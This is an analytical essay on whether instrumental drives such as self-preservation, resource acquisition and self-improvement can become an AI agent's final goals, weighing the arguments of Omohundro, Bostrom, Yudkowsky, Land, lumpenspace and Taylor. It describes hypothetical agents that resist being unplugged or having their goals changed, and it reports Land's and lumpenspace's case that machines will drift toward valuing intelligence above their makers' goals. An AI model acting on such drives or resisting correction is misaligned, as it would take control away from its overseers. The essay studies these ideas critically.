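# Do Convergent Instrumental Drives Become an Agent's Final Goals?

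## Final goals, instrumental goals and the drives that serve almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means. An agent is anything that picks its actions for the outcomes they lead to, which covers people, companies and some computer programs. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win yacht races will both do better with more money, and both have to stay alive. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea in the 2000s because it seemed to imply that future machines, whatever their goals, would probably gather resources and try to stop people from switching them off.

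If agents of every kind spend their time gathering resources, growing more capable and staying in existence, perhaps their goals amount to nothing more than this in practice, and the malaria cure or the yacht race no longer affects what they do. Some writers believe this. Others reply that a means stays subordinate to its end however much time it takes up, and a third group holds that training can turn a means into an end even if reasoning cannot. The dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions, partly because "the drives become the goal" can mean at least four things.

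### Means and ends

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Many authors call a final goal a "terminal goal" or "terminal value". Saying that a machine "wants" an outcome here means that its choices favour that outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for it. The shopper then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. Driving to the supermarket is now pointless, so the shopper takes the keys back out and has a chocolate pizza delivered instead. The shopper had wanted the keys only as a means of getting chocolate, but still wanted chocolate after the news and found another way to get it.

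People easily tell final goals from instrumental ones in everyday tasks such as cooking, but Yudkowsky thinks they confuse the two when they talk about goals in the abstract, partly because English uses the same verb for both. A man can want his sister to live, and he can want to give her penicillin. Yudkowsky replaces the verb with a calculation. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how desirable it is (1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies), and each action gets a probability for each outcome. The sister lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities weighted by these probabilities, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0.3. The calculation assigns utility only to outcomes, so giving penicillin has an expected utility but no utility of its own. If the brother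 came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it, but his final goal would be the same.

Instrumental goals do not appear in this model, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They appear once the model includes chains of events. If some state B nearly always leads to C, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming at B. Yudkowsky regards an instrumental goal as only a computational shortcut, which the planner should drop wherever B does not lead to C. For example, a driver who needs to get into the car does not tear off the door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky warns against thinking that instrumental values have "some strange life of their own".

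But his model describes an ideal planner. It sets the standard a means should meet, without settling whether brains and trained programs, which store shortcuts, always discard them when they stop being useful.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical scores, has its own pair of terms for the distinction. Reward (r) scores what is wanted for itself in a state. Value (V) adds what the agent expects that state to lead to. Because most such agents count later rewards for less, the calculation multiplies whatever comes one step later by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1:

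V(state) = r(state) + γ × V(next state)

Suppose a key opens a chest whose contents are worth 10, and opening it takes one step. Holding the key is worth nothing in itself, so its reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the chest is two steps away, the value falls to 8.1, but the reward is still 0.

Another agent, which gets a reward of 9 for the key itself, also picks up the key, and as long as the chest is full an observer may be unable to tell which agent is which. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the rewards behind people's choices, on similar grounds. It points out that a reward function cannot represent whether a person values one thing because of its expected contribution to another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example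 of Alice, who eats vegetables for the sake of her health. A system that learns her goals from her choices may treat the vegetables as rewarding in themselves. Such a system still values what Alice values, but the paper constructs a simple environment in which an agent with this confusion brings about highly undesirable outcomes.

### The drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies. He called these drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) listed five instrumental goals and named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue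 them. Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists mostly overlap.

| 2008 list | 2012 list | Why it serves almost any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | A better algorithm or faster learning improves everything the agent does afterwards. |
| Clear goals and rational choice | Cognitive enhancement, in part | An agent with muddled preferences spends resources and gets nothing that it values in return. |
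| Preserving the utility function | Goal-content integrity | An agent that still has its goal tomorrow is more likely to work for it tomorrow. |
| Protecting the measure of utility from corruption | No counterpart | An agent that tampers with its own score gets a high score and none of what the score stood for. |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | An agent that no longer exists can do nothing for its goal. |
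| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Nearly every project uses up space, time, matter and energy. |
| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection | Better methods get more of whatever the agent wants out of the same inputs. |

In the table, a utility function is the rule that assigns each outcome its utility. The entry on rational choice rests on an argument from economics. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the argument with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. He drives in circles, using up time and fuel, and never ends up better off by his own standards.

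Omohundro's favourite example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives it a utility function that rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games without power. Playing checkers as well would mean less chess, so it resists anyone who wants to make that change. It also has a use for money, which can buy chess books and tutors. Its utility function has no term for survival or money, and it seeks both because they help it win at chess.

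Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower sometimes resists. He notes that filling out a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Because the word suggests craving, it makes it easy to confuse "useful for almost any goal" with "wanted for its own sake". This report uses "drive" for convenience, to mean only the instrumental goals in the table.

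These drives do not serve every goal in every situation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that shares its goal with a stronger one and concludes that it should destroy itself to get out of the stronger one's way. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the condition formally by comparing two plans that start from the same situation, differ in one action and then continue by the same rule. One action is a better means than the other if its plan has the higher expected result, given the costs, the alternatives and a particular model of the environment. Whether a trained system recognises such an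 incentive and acts on it is a separate empirical question.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's term "hypothetical necessity" to instrumental goals, meaning that certain conditions are necessary only given a particular end. In Fourie's view, an AI system's ends come from the people who design, train and deploy it.

### Any intelligence, any goal

Bostrom pairs convergence with the orthogonality thesis. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any purpose. A brilliant machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or to making paperclips. He allows for a few weak constraints. For example, a very simple system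 may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. It doesn't cover how common they are, how easy they are to build or whether they last. The thesis could still be true if every long-lived agent in the universe wanted only resources and survival, because the paperclip maker would remain a possible agent that had died out or changed. The thesis therefore doesn't settle whether drives can replace goals, though people on both sides sometimes argue as if it did.

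Together, the two theses create a puzzle, because agents will do many of the same things even though their final goals can differ without limit.

### Four meanings of one claim

The claim that the drives become an agent's de facto final values combines four separate claims. A few invented cases show that each can be true while the other three are false.

On the behavioural reading, an agent's final goal makes no difference to what it does. Suppose two machines are on separate remote planets, and one's goal is to count sand while the other's is to make stamps. For both, the best plan begins with ten thousand years of building power stations and computers, but an exploding star destroys both planets in year nine thousand. Swapping their goals at the start would not have changed any of their actions. Yet neither machine had a competitor or wanted power stations for their own sake, and each had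 a real final goal, though it was destroyed before it could start counting sand or making stamps.

On the motivational reading, the agent comes to want what the drives aim at for its own sake. Suppose a man saves for forty years to found a library, but grows fond of the money and dies rich without founding it. If he had still wanted the library, he would have spent the money, so his final goal made a great deal of difference to what he did, and the behavioural reading is false of him. Competition did not force this change on him, and his neighbours' final goals have not changed.

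On the selection reading, which concerns populations, the agents that survive competition are those that hold the drives as final goals. Suppose that ninety firms out of a hundred want something besides growth, such as handsome furniture, and spend money on it, while ten want only growth and reinvest everything. After fifty years only the ten remain. No firm changed its goal, so the motivational reading is false here. The behavioural reading must be false too, because the ninety lost the market by spending on their other goals, and competition cannot weed out a goal that makes no difference to behaviour. A writer who argues both that all agents behave alike whatever they want and that competition favours those that want only growth needs to explain when goals begin to affect behaviour.

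On the no-other-purposes reading, a version of which the British philosopher Nick Land defends, the drives are the only real purposes. This is a claim about what counts as a purpose. If it is right, "making stamps" describes the stamp machine's wiring, and only survival, growth and the like are purposes. The stamp machine still makes stamps and the sand counter still counts sand, so what other people call their final goals still affects what they do. Neither machine has converted from one purpose to another, because it never had any purpose besides the drives. The reading also doesn't imply anything about which agent would win a competition.

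### The devaluation test

A fairly simple way to tell a means from an end is to make the end worthless or unreachable and see whether the agent still pursues the means. Psychologists have long run this devaluation test on animals, and the earthquake in Yudkowsky's story is an informal version of it. He suggests a similar test for finding out where one's own values come from, which is to ask "Would you do X if Y". In the key example, if a thief empties the chest, the key's value drops from 9 to 0 for an agent that wanted it for the sake of the chest, and that agent leaves it on the floor. An agent with a reward of 9 for the key itself still picks it up.

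Removing an end to see whether the agent still pursues the means is a harder test to apply to these drives than to a key. A key opens one chest, but money and computing power are useful for nearly any goal, so an agent that loses one end may keep collecting them for others. The test also requires the agent itself to believe that no chance worth pursuing is left. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking has no significant downside and some tiny doubt remains to reduce. An agent can therefore accumulate resources endlessly after the job looks finished, even though its final goal has never changed. Habit is a further complication, since an agent that stored the key's value as 9 last week may act on that figure for a while after a thief has emptied the chest.

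Researchers can also break the link between means and end instead of spoiling the end. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did something close to this with large language models. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two final ones and a probability of getting from each start to each finish. For example, the chance of the good ending might be 70% from one start and 20% from the other. The researchers then checked whether a model's preferences over all four situations fitted a value function calculated from rewards at the endings alone. The fit improved as the models got larger, and it disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. This is decent evidence that larger models value some situations as means. However, it concerns only the preferences that models express, and the scenarios did not test whether any of the drives had become an end.

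Of the four readings, the test bears most directly on the motivational one, because it checks whether the agent wants the means for its own sake. It is less useful for the behavioural reading. If an agent stops gathering resources when its goal becomes worthless, then having some live goal made a difference. But the behavioural reading is about which goal the agent has, and checking that requires swapping one live goal for another and comparing what the agent does. For the selection reading, the test can show whether the survivors of a competition hold the drives as ends, but showing that competition caused this also requires a record of the losers. The test cannot settle the no-other-purposes reading. If an agent ignores the key once the chest is empty, it was evidently after the contents, but a defender of that reading can reply that being after the contents was only ever wiring.

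## The case that the drives are the only real goals

Nick Land argued in 2013 that the drives are the only real goals, in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality". He objects to the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from somewhere else and intelligence only serves them. Land points out that even his opponents accept that one group of values comes with advanced intelligence itself, the drives that Omohundro described. He concludes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". Malcolm Pollack (2017) reproduces the central passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

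His main argument is that whatever an animal now wants for its own sake began as something useful to its ancestors. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value," he writes, hypertrophy being the overgrowth of a tissue or organ. He adds that anyone who looks outside nature for "sovereign purposes" is leaving science behind and has no prospect of finding any. He also regards the improvement of intelligence as the greatest of the drives, and he expects a mind that works on its own improvement to outcompete one that serves some other goal. These are claims about what purposes are, unlike a 2008 proposal that people should adopt the drives as their values.

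The argument has five steps:

1. Almost any goal requires the drives, so any advanced intelligence will have them. Both sides accept this, and it supports none of the four readings by itself.
2. Nature has only ever produced final values by enlarging instrumental ones. This supports the motivational reading, although the change happens to a line of animals over many generations and not to a single agent.
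3. Purposes cannot come from outside nature. This supports the no-other-purposes reading, because it removes rival candidates such as the will of God.
4. So the drives are the only real purposes. This is the no-other-purposes reading itself.
5. A mind that works on its own intelligence will outcompete a mind that serves any other goal. This supports the selection reading.

Nothing here supports the behavioural reading, and step 5 contradicts it, because competition can only act on goals that affect behaviour.

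The conclusion in step 4 doesn't follow from the claims about nature, even if both are true. The human taste for sweetness may have begun as a way of finding calories, but someone who drinks diet cola for the taste gets almost none. That person wants sweetness for its own sake, and sweetness isn't one of Omohundro's drives. If Land answers that the taste is only wiring, the same is true of the wish to stay alive, which evolution produced in the same way. He needs some standard by which survival counts as a real purpose and sweetness doesn't. He suggests that the drives belong to intelligence as such, since every advanced mind needs them. But if "real" means "shared by every advanced mind", the conclusion is true almost by definition, and it gives no reason to expect a mind with an unusual goal to neglect that goal. A commenter in a 2026 debate on the discussion forum LessWrong similarly asked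 why a value should count for less because other minds don't converge on it.

Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible, since love, justice and loyalty may all be adaptations. He calls the claim about looking outside nature a statement of faith, because Land can't know what such a search would find. He also thinks Land fairly challenges anyone who believes in higher purposes to say what stands at the top of the hierarchy, and his own answer is that it has to be God. Land takes the absence of purposes outside nature to rule out every goal except the drives. Pollack replies that if nothing stands at the top, he is free to choose any goal he likes, such as the health and happiness of human societies or loving his neighbour. Pollack's argument seems stronger to me, because the absence of purposes outside nature only rules out one place they could come from.

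In a separate post on what he calls the will to think, Land imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee, because he would need the pill to think the changes through. Land treats this as a yes-or-no choice that depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He believes refusing the pill is self-contradictory and, in the long run of history, unsustainable. A LessWrong commenter objected that Gandhi could also look for a safer way to get smarter, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. Jessica Taylor, who has written a long review of Land's blog posts, replied that thinking hard about that question would itself change his values. The commenter answered that some people do think about it and decide to keep the values they have.

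Land's wording also weakens his argument, because a person who trusts intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing wants to do the right thing and takes the pill as a means to that end.

### The 2026 version

The fullest recent version of the argument is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, who names Land as a strong influence. Lumpenspace concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that strange minds are possible, and that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A machine can understand exactly what its makers meant and still not care. Even a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, may be possible. Lumpenspace denies only that people should expect a machine that reflects on and improves itself to stay bound to a crude goal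 left over from training. If such machines converge on anything, lumpenspace thinks it will be the improvement of intelligence, with no guarantee that this goes well for humans.

Lumpenspace distinguishes "logical orthogonality", the claim that strange minds are possible, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that real training and competition could plausibly produce crude goals. William Gillis had made a similar distinction in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), where he remarked that a state can exist in the space of possible minds without being stable or at all probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion to the wording of Stuart Armstrong, who helped to popularize the thesis. He seems to have meant that few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but his wording more naturally suggests that all of them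 are about equally likely.

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis* states the strong form of the thesis, which lumpenspace's title refers to. It holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But if aliens offered a fortune for each paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips should be able to work it out too.

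Several commenters complained that lumpenspace was attacking a claim nobody holds. One said that the strong form of the thesis concerns what a builder with a deep understanding of minds could make, and that it is trivially false that a competitive environment is equally likely to produce every goal. Lumpenspace replied by quoting an Effective Altruism Forum post that reported a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The sample is tiny, and someone who holds only the narrow view could have given the same answer. The complaint seems fair about the title, but it doesn't address the prediction about which goals will last, which is the part that bears on whether the drives replace other goals.

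### The cost of keeping a crude goal

Lumpenspace's first argument for the prediction is that keeping a crude goal takes a lot of resources. A goal refers to things in the world, so it depends on the agent's ontology, its inventory of what exists. Paperclips are in the everyday human inventory but not in that of fundamental physics. As a machine's science improves, its inventory changes, and each time a machine that still wants paperclips has to work out which arrangements of the new basic entities count as paperclips. It also has to keep wanting them after learning that the goal was an accident, reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that don't have to do any of this. Lumpenspace grants that a paperclip maximizer could do all this, but because the translation uses resources, it may lose a ruthless competition to a machine that seeks power directly.

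Whether this matters depends on how the computing power needed for translation grows with the machine. Suppose two machines each start with 100 units of computing power, and each doubles whatever it reinvests in a round. If translation takes 1% of the paperclip machine's power every round, its rival will be about 2.7 times as large after 100 rounds and will keep pulling away. If translation takes a fixed 1 unit a round, the paperclip machine settles at about 98% of its rival's size. I find the fixed amount more plausible while a machine is only accumulating, because it needs to know little more than that energy and computers help make paperclips. That should stay true under almost any revision of physics. The detailed translation can wait until the machine starts making paperclips.

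A machine that wants more intelligence would also have to translate its goal whenever its ontology changed, because intelligence is a property of whole minds and, like a paperclip, is not part of fundamental physics. A commenter made the related point that there are endlessly many ways to have more intelligence and endlessly many directions in which to do more mathematics. The machine would have to decide which of them counted as more, and decide again after each change in its ontology. Lumpenspace could reply that whatever wins is by definition more intelligent, but that would make winning the goal instead of intelligence.

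Commenters also doubted that a new ontology disturbs goals very much. One observed that physics undergraduates don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that gaining or losing a belief in God can change what people want. Both observations seem right, so some changes of ontology disturb goals and others don't. Lumpenspace replied that the argument was about enormous increases in intelligence, which a college course doesn't provide. The first commenter pointed out that this attributes the shift in goals to the extra intelligence rather than the new ontology, since students can change their ontology and keep their goals.

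### Goals that change without converging

Lumpenspace also finds it hard to believe that a machine could be clever enough to conquer the world and yet "oblivious enough to never notice its terminal target is a training artifact". One commenter predicted Yudkowsky would reply that the machine will notice and won't care. People know that their values are by-products of evolution, yet they still care about their friends and children. The commenter added that lumpenspace's arguments about competition and computing costs give a machine no reason to reject a goal because of where it came from. I think this objection succeeds. An agent judges its goals by what it already wants, so a paperclip maximizer that discovers the origin of its goal will ask whether the discovery helps it make paperclips.

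Lumpenspace cites human history as evidence that goals loosen as minds improve. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping the cosmic microwave background. The desire for status led to rockets, category theory, Antarctic expeditions and "people ruining their lives over chess". Lumpenspace infers that a machine's goals would change at least as much, and that a very intelligent machine is therefore unlikely to be rigidly attached to paperclips.

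This is reasonable evidence that goals change, but the examples suggest that they move away from the drives. A person who ruins their life over chess has given up money, and perhaps health, for a game. Lumpenspace also mentions monasteries and birth control, and neither is an obvious way to accumulate resources or to survive. In these cases intelligence seems to have given people a wider range of final goals, many of which work against the drives. Commenters on Land's posts agreed that learning new things can change values, but said that the universe can still go many different ways and agents can choose among them. To show that goals become the drives, and don't merely change, lumpenspace needs something that pushes every goal in the same direction.

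### Selection

Lumpenspace claims that among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments, those whose goals involve gaining intelligence, keeping options open and building better models of the world have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". A claw helps an animal in one niche, but intelligence helps in all of them, so the winners should be agents that keep upgrading themselves rather than agents that fill space with copies of one thing. However, a paperclip maximizer can do science and hoard computing power now and make paperclips later, without valuing either for its own sake. Lumpenspace accepts this, but replies that competition tests more than one round of planning, because an agent's motives also have to hold up under reflection, new ontologies and surprises. Lumpenspace expects the same pressure on an agent with no rivals left, since it must still repair itself, police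 its descendants and anticipate threats. But these are all reasons for a paperclip maximizer to value intelligence as a means.

Even if lumpenspace is right about the winners, selection changes which agents exist, not what any one of them wants. The paperclip maximizer that loses may want paperclips to the end, and the machine that beats it may have wanted intelligence from the start. It also isn't clear that competition favours great intelligence. One commenter noted that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that a world of easily copied programs might favour huge numbers of quick, varied and fairly simple agents. Another argued that thinking uses energy, so competition over a fixed supply removes any intelligence that doesn't gain more energy than it uses, and the eventual winner could be a swarm of probes just clever enough to spread and feed. Lumpenspace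 answered that ants aren't competing with people for the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Taylor expected the winning side in a conflict between space-faring groups to combine several kinds of mind, including very intelligent ones. These replies make it likely that some highly intelligent agents would survive, but they don't show that the survivors would want intelligence above everything else.

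### Means and ends at the limit

In the debate under the essay, lumpenspace went further, saying that the drives are likely to become final goals and that the distinction between means and ends breaks down at the limit. These claims are in tension, because drives can become final goals only if the distinction still holds. If it breaks down, it no longer makes sense to ask whether an agent wants intelligence for its own sake, and the motivational reading has no content.

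The example of the key and the chest lets us check what happens at the limit. With the same discount factor, the key's value falls from 9 to about 0.05 if the chest is 50 steps away, and to zero if the agent will never reach it. So for this kind of planner, a means loses its value if its end is always further off, and it doesn't become an end itself. An agent that keeps improving itself forever, with no prospect of using the improvement, must have a reward for improvement itself. Lumpenspace would object that real neural networks are messy physical objects, not ideal planners. That is fair, but it applies at every level of intelligence, so it doesn't show that something special happens at the limit.

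Taylor discussed a case in which a machine has to choose between improving its intelligence and making more paperclips. A machine whose final goal is paperclips chooses paperclips, and from then on it is less intelligent than it could have been. She allowed that the choice might not come up until late in the history of the universe, and she thought the plausibility of such a machine was open to dispute. Until then, the machine could look exactly like one that wanted only intelligence, so in this example the difference between intelligence as a means and intelligence as an end becomes visible only when the machine has to choose.

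Another commenter, replying to Land's posts, noticed that self-preservation depends on what the agent counts as itself. If, for example, the part of itself that an agent wants to preserve includes ensuring that a forest survives, its drive to preserve itself leads to the same behaviour as a final goal of preserving the forest. Land would be right that this agent has no purpose except self-preservation, but it would protect the forest just as well.

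Part of lumpenspace's case is the judgement that a universe organized around paperclips would have no value, while growing intelligence is the only known process that can create new value. A commenter agreed that more intelligent humans would be good, but strongly denied that this makes an explosion of machine intelligence good. Lumpenspace's judgement can't support the prediction in any case, because lumpenspace has conceded that a machine can understand what is valuable without wanting it.

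### What would change lumpenspace's mind

To lumpenspace's credit, the essay lists five observations that would count against it. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology. Another is that reflection does not unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems. If researchers found the opposite, they would show only that goals drift, which many of lumpenspace's critics already accept.

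The most useful item on the list concerns systems that can modify themselves. Lumpenspace's argument would be weaker if such systems protected arbitrary inherited goals without drifting toward "generalized option-expansion", roughly a general preference for being able to do more things. Lumpenspace thus predicts both that the goals will change and in which direction. The other two items are about competition. The argument would also be weaker if agents that aim at intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments, or if a single system locked in a crude goal before any competition could act on it.

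One commenter agreed with the general idea but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. Part of the difficulty is that an agent with almost any goal will try to keep its options open, so both sides predict this behaviour in capable systems. A researcher would therefore learn very little from observing more of it. A devaluation test on the system's original goal would be more informative.

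### Taylor's oblique view

Taylor takes an intermediate position, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. Lumpenspace cites it in support and then goes beyond it. Land prefers the image of a diagonal to the orthogonality thesis's two perpendicular axes. Taylor interprets the diagonal as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She rejects both that claim and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. On her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same, because some parts of an agent are in between.

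Her case against convergence comes from the standard theory of ideal reasoning. An ideal chooser has consistent preferences, so it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, but the theory doesn't specify which function. An ideal learner begins with prior probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. If no evidence could bear on a question, its prior can stay the same. So two perfectly rational agents could agree about everything testable and still want different things forever.

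The same theory gives her a reason to think that values do shift. Perfectly consistent choice takes far too much computation in a complicated world, so less intelligent agents will have inconsistent preferences. Omohundro's traveller, who keeps driving between the same three cities, is a small example. Three cities make three pairs to choose between, and so eight possible sets of choices. Two of these are circular, and the other six are rankings. A traveller who gets smarter and notices the circle will presumably move to one of the six rankings. His greater intelligence has then changed what he wants, so the two aren't independent. But it hasn't determined which city he ranks first, or made him want fuel for its own sake.

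Taylor also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and rates carrying an umbrella at 6 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. The expected utility is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. Someone else who puts the chance of rain at 75%, and rates the umbrella at 4 in the rain and −4 in dry weather, also gets an expected utility of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2. Scaling the utilities of every other action in the same way, in inverse proportion to the change in probability, makes the two people agree on every possible action. Since beliefs change with intelligence, Taylor doubts that anyone can separate out a set of values that stays fixed. She considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency, because an opponent could say that one component of beliefs also stays fixed while the rest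 improve.

She is closer to lumpenspace on changes of ontology. She knows of no satisfactory general way to carry a goal over from one inventory of the world to another, and says she would change her mind on that argument if someone found one. She suspects that paperclips are a natural goal at about the human level of intelligence and an increasingly awkward one above it. She calls Land overconfident, but agrees with him that an agent that refuses to think further for fear of losing its current values puts itself at a competitive disadvantage in the long run.

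Taylor describes one way a machine could lose its original goal. In her example, a mind has several components, one of which scores possible futures by a simple fixed rule. The other components get smarter while the scorer stays the same. In time they might develop their own drives, work around the scorer and steer the whole system toward ends the scorer never represented. Human brains may have done something like this to the rewards evolution gave them. She notes that a defender of fixed goals could accept this and say that the machine would settle on a final goal later, once it was intelligent. On this view, its makers' goal would be gone by then, but the new one could still be almost anything.

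## The case that instrumental goals stay subordinate

In 2008, Roko Mijic proposed that people should adopt the drives as their final goals. He called them "universal instrumental values", the things that most agents would pursue as means whatever their final goals. He was blogging about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their present limits, and he wanted a morality more objective than a list of things humans happen to like.

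Richard Hollerith had been working for longer on a similar idea called "goal system zero". It called for making the process that carries out goals more secure and robust, and for improving that process's model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology. He thought the first would probably mean sending machines from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. Under either scheme, security and knowledge would be worth having even if nobody ever used them for anything else.

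A reader of Mijic's blog raised an early problem. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and another wants as much suffering as possible. The drives are useful to both, but each wants the resources and intelligence to go to agents on its own side, and each would accept less for everyone if that held the other side back. Mijic replied that he had meant each agent considered by itself. In that case, the two agree about the means only in the sense that each wants them for itself, as two chess players each want to win.

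### A car with no destination

Yudkowsky responded in *Invisible Frameworks*, a post of 22 August 2008. He noted that no means is strictly universal, because for any button there is a possible mind that wants only to leave it alone, but he put little weight on this, since most minds would still press a button that gave them free energy. His main objection was that an agent that only presses such buttons keeps losing its purposes. Someone who drives to buy chocolate and to get to dinner parties may notice that every intelligent agent finds travel useful. If that is a reason to value travel for its own sake, the person should start driving around without a destination. Yudkowsky described the proposal as "losing purposes and double-counting expected utilities".

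He suspected that Mijic had missed this because Mijic's examples, such as creativity, were things people already like. Mijic had not written down in advance a procedure that would admit creativity and exclude driving. One commenter offered a harsher example. Destroying every agent whose goals might differ from one's own would help nearly anyone, so it ought to qualify too. Another replied that animals seldom wage war on the rest of their species, because war uses up a lot of resources and they have more productive things to do. But that reply works only if destruction is a means to something else. An agent that wanted destruction for its own sake would be willing to use its resources on it.

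Yudkowsky also doubted that the proposal was as objective as it looked. The question "How many agents do X?" has a single answer once someone decides how to weigh the possible minds and what counts as doing X. The same is true of "How much health is there in this region?", and an agent need not care about either answer. A paperclip maximizer would not be moved by the fact that most agents do X, as Mijic was. In the comments, Mijic came to agree with most of this. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which people can reject. He still thought it might be possible to define a "canonical" set of values, but asked who would care.

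The exchange was about what people should value, but an agent might still do something foolish. The remark about double counting is more useful for prediction, because it explains why a competent agent would see making a means into a final goal as a loss.

### Why a maximizer would not promote a means

Yudkowsky had already described how an AI's subgoals should relate to its final goals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his 2001 plan for building a benevolent machine. He calls a final goal a "supergoal". In the design he calls "cleanly causal", the goal system contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal is just a belief that one event leads to another, and its desirability is "leads-to-supergoal-ness". The machine's one supergoal is Friendliness, roughly benevolence toward people, so self-improvement is desirable only as far as it serves that.

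He also wrote that the fact that many goal systems share a subgoal "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". Convergence is a fact about a population of agents, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity is equally useful to one agent whether or not ten thousand others also need electricity.

An invented example shows what an agent would lose by making an instrumental goal final. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to treat malaria patients, and each patient treated is worth 1. It has $10,000, and it can treat up to 600 patients in the city for $10 each and any number in remote villages for $25 each. Before spending anything, it can keep its final goal, add a liking for money worth 0.05 per dollar held, or replace the goal with that liking for money.

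| Future self | What it does | Patients treated | Score by its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unchanged | Treats the city, then spends the other $4,000 in the villages | 760 | 760 |
| Money added | Treats the city and keeps $4,000 | 600 | 600 + 200 = 800 |
| Money only | Keeps $10,000 | 0 | 500 |

The self that values money as well as patients stops when it reaches the villages, because it values keeping $25 at 1.25 and treating a patient at 1. By its own values, it has done better than the unchanged self. But the agent deciding whether to change its goal doesn't have those values yet. It wants patients treated, so it compares totals of 760, 600 and 0 patients and leaves its goal unchanged.

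The double counting happens in the second row. Before any rewriting, $25 already had a value of 1 in the villages because it could pay for a patient. Adding 0.05 per dollar gives the same $25 another 1.25, as if its usefulness were a second good besides the patient. In reinforcement learning terms, the money already had a value, and promotion also gives it a reward.

The result depends on the rewrite having no other effects. Suppose that a weaker liking for money, worth 0.03 per dollar, would make the agent a keener fundraiser and increase its budget to $15,000. The rewritten agent would value $25 in hand at 0.75, less than it values treating a patient, so it would still treat the villages and reach 600 + 360 = 960 people. The agent would now serve its present goal better by making the change. A maximizer can therefore come to want money for its own sake, but only because the change helps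 patients, and only up to the strength at which it stops helping them.

Bostrom lists several situations of this type. An agent that others don't trust might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let potential partners verify this, to get better deals. Other people may have preferences about the agent's goals that it has reason to satisfy or frustrate. The agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, if part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete that part. This last situation comes closest to lumpenspace's argument about the disadvantage of keeping a crude goal, but an agent that deleted its whole goal would save some memory and lose its reason for accumulating resources.

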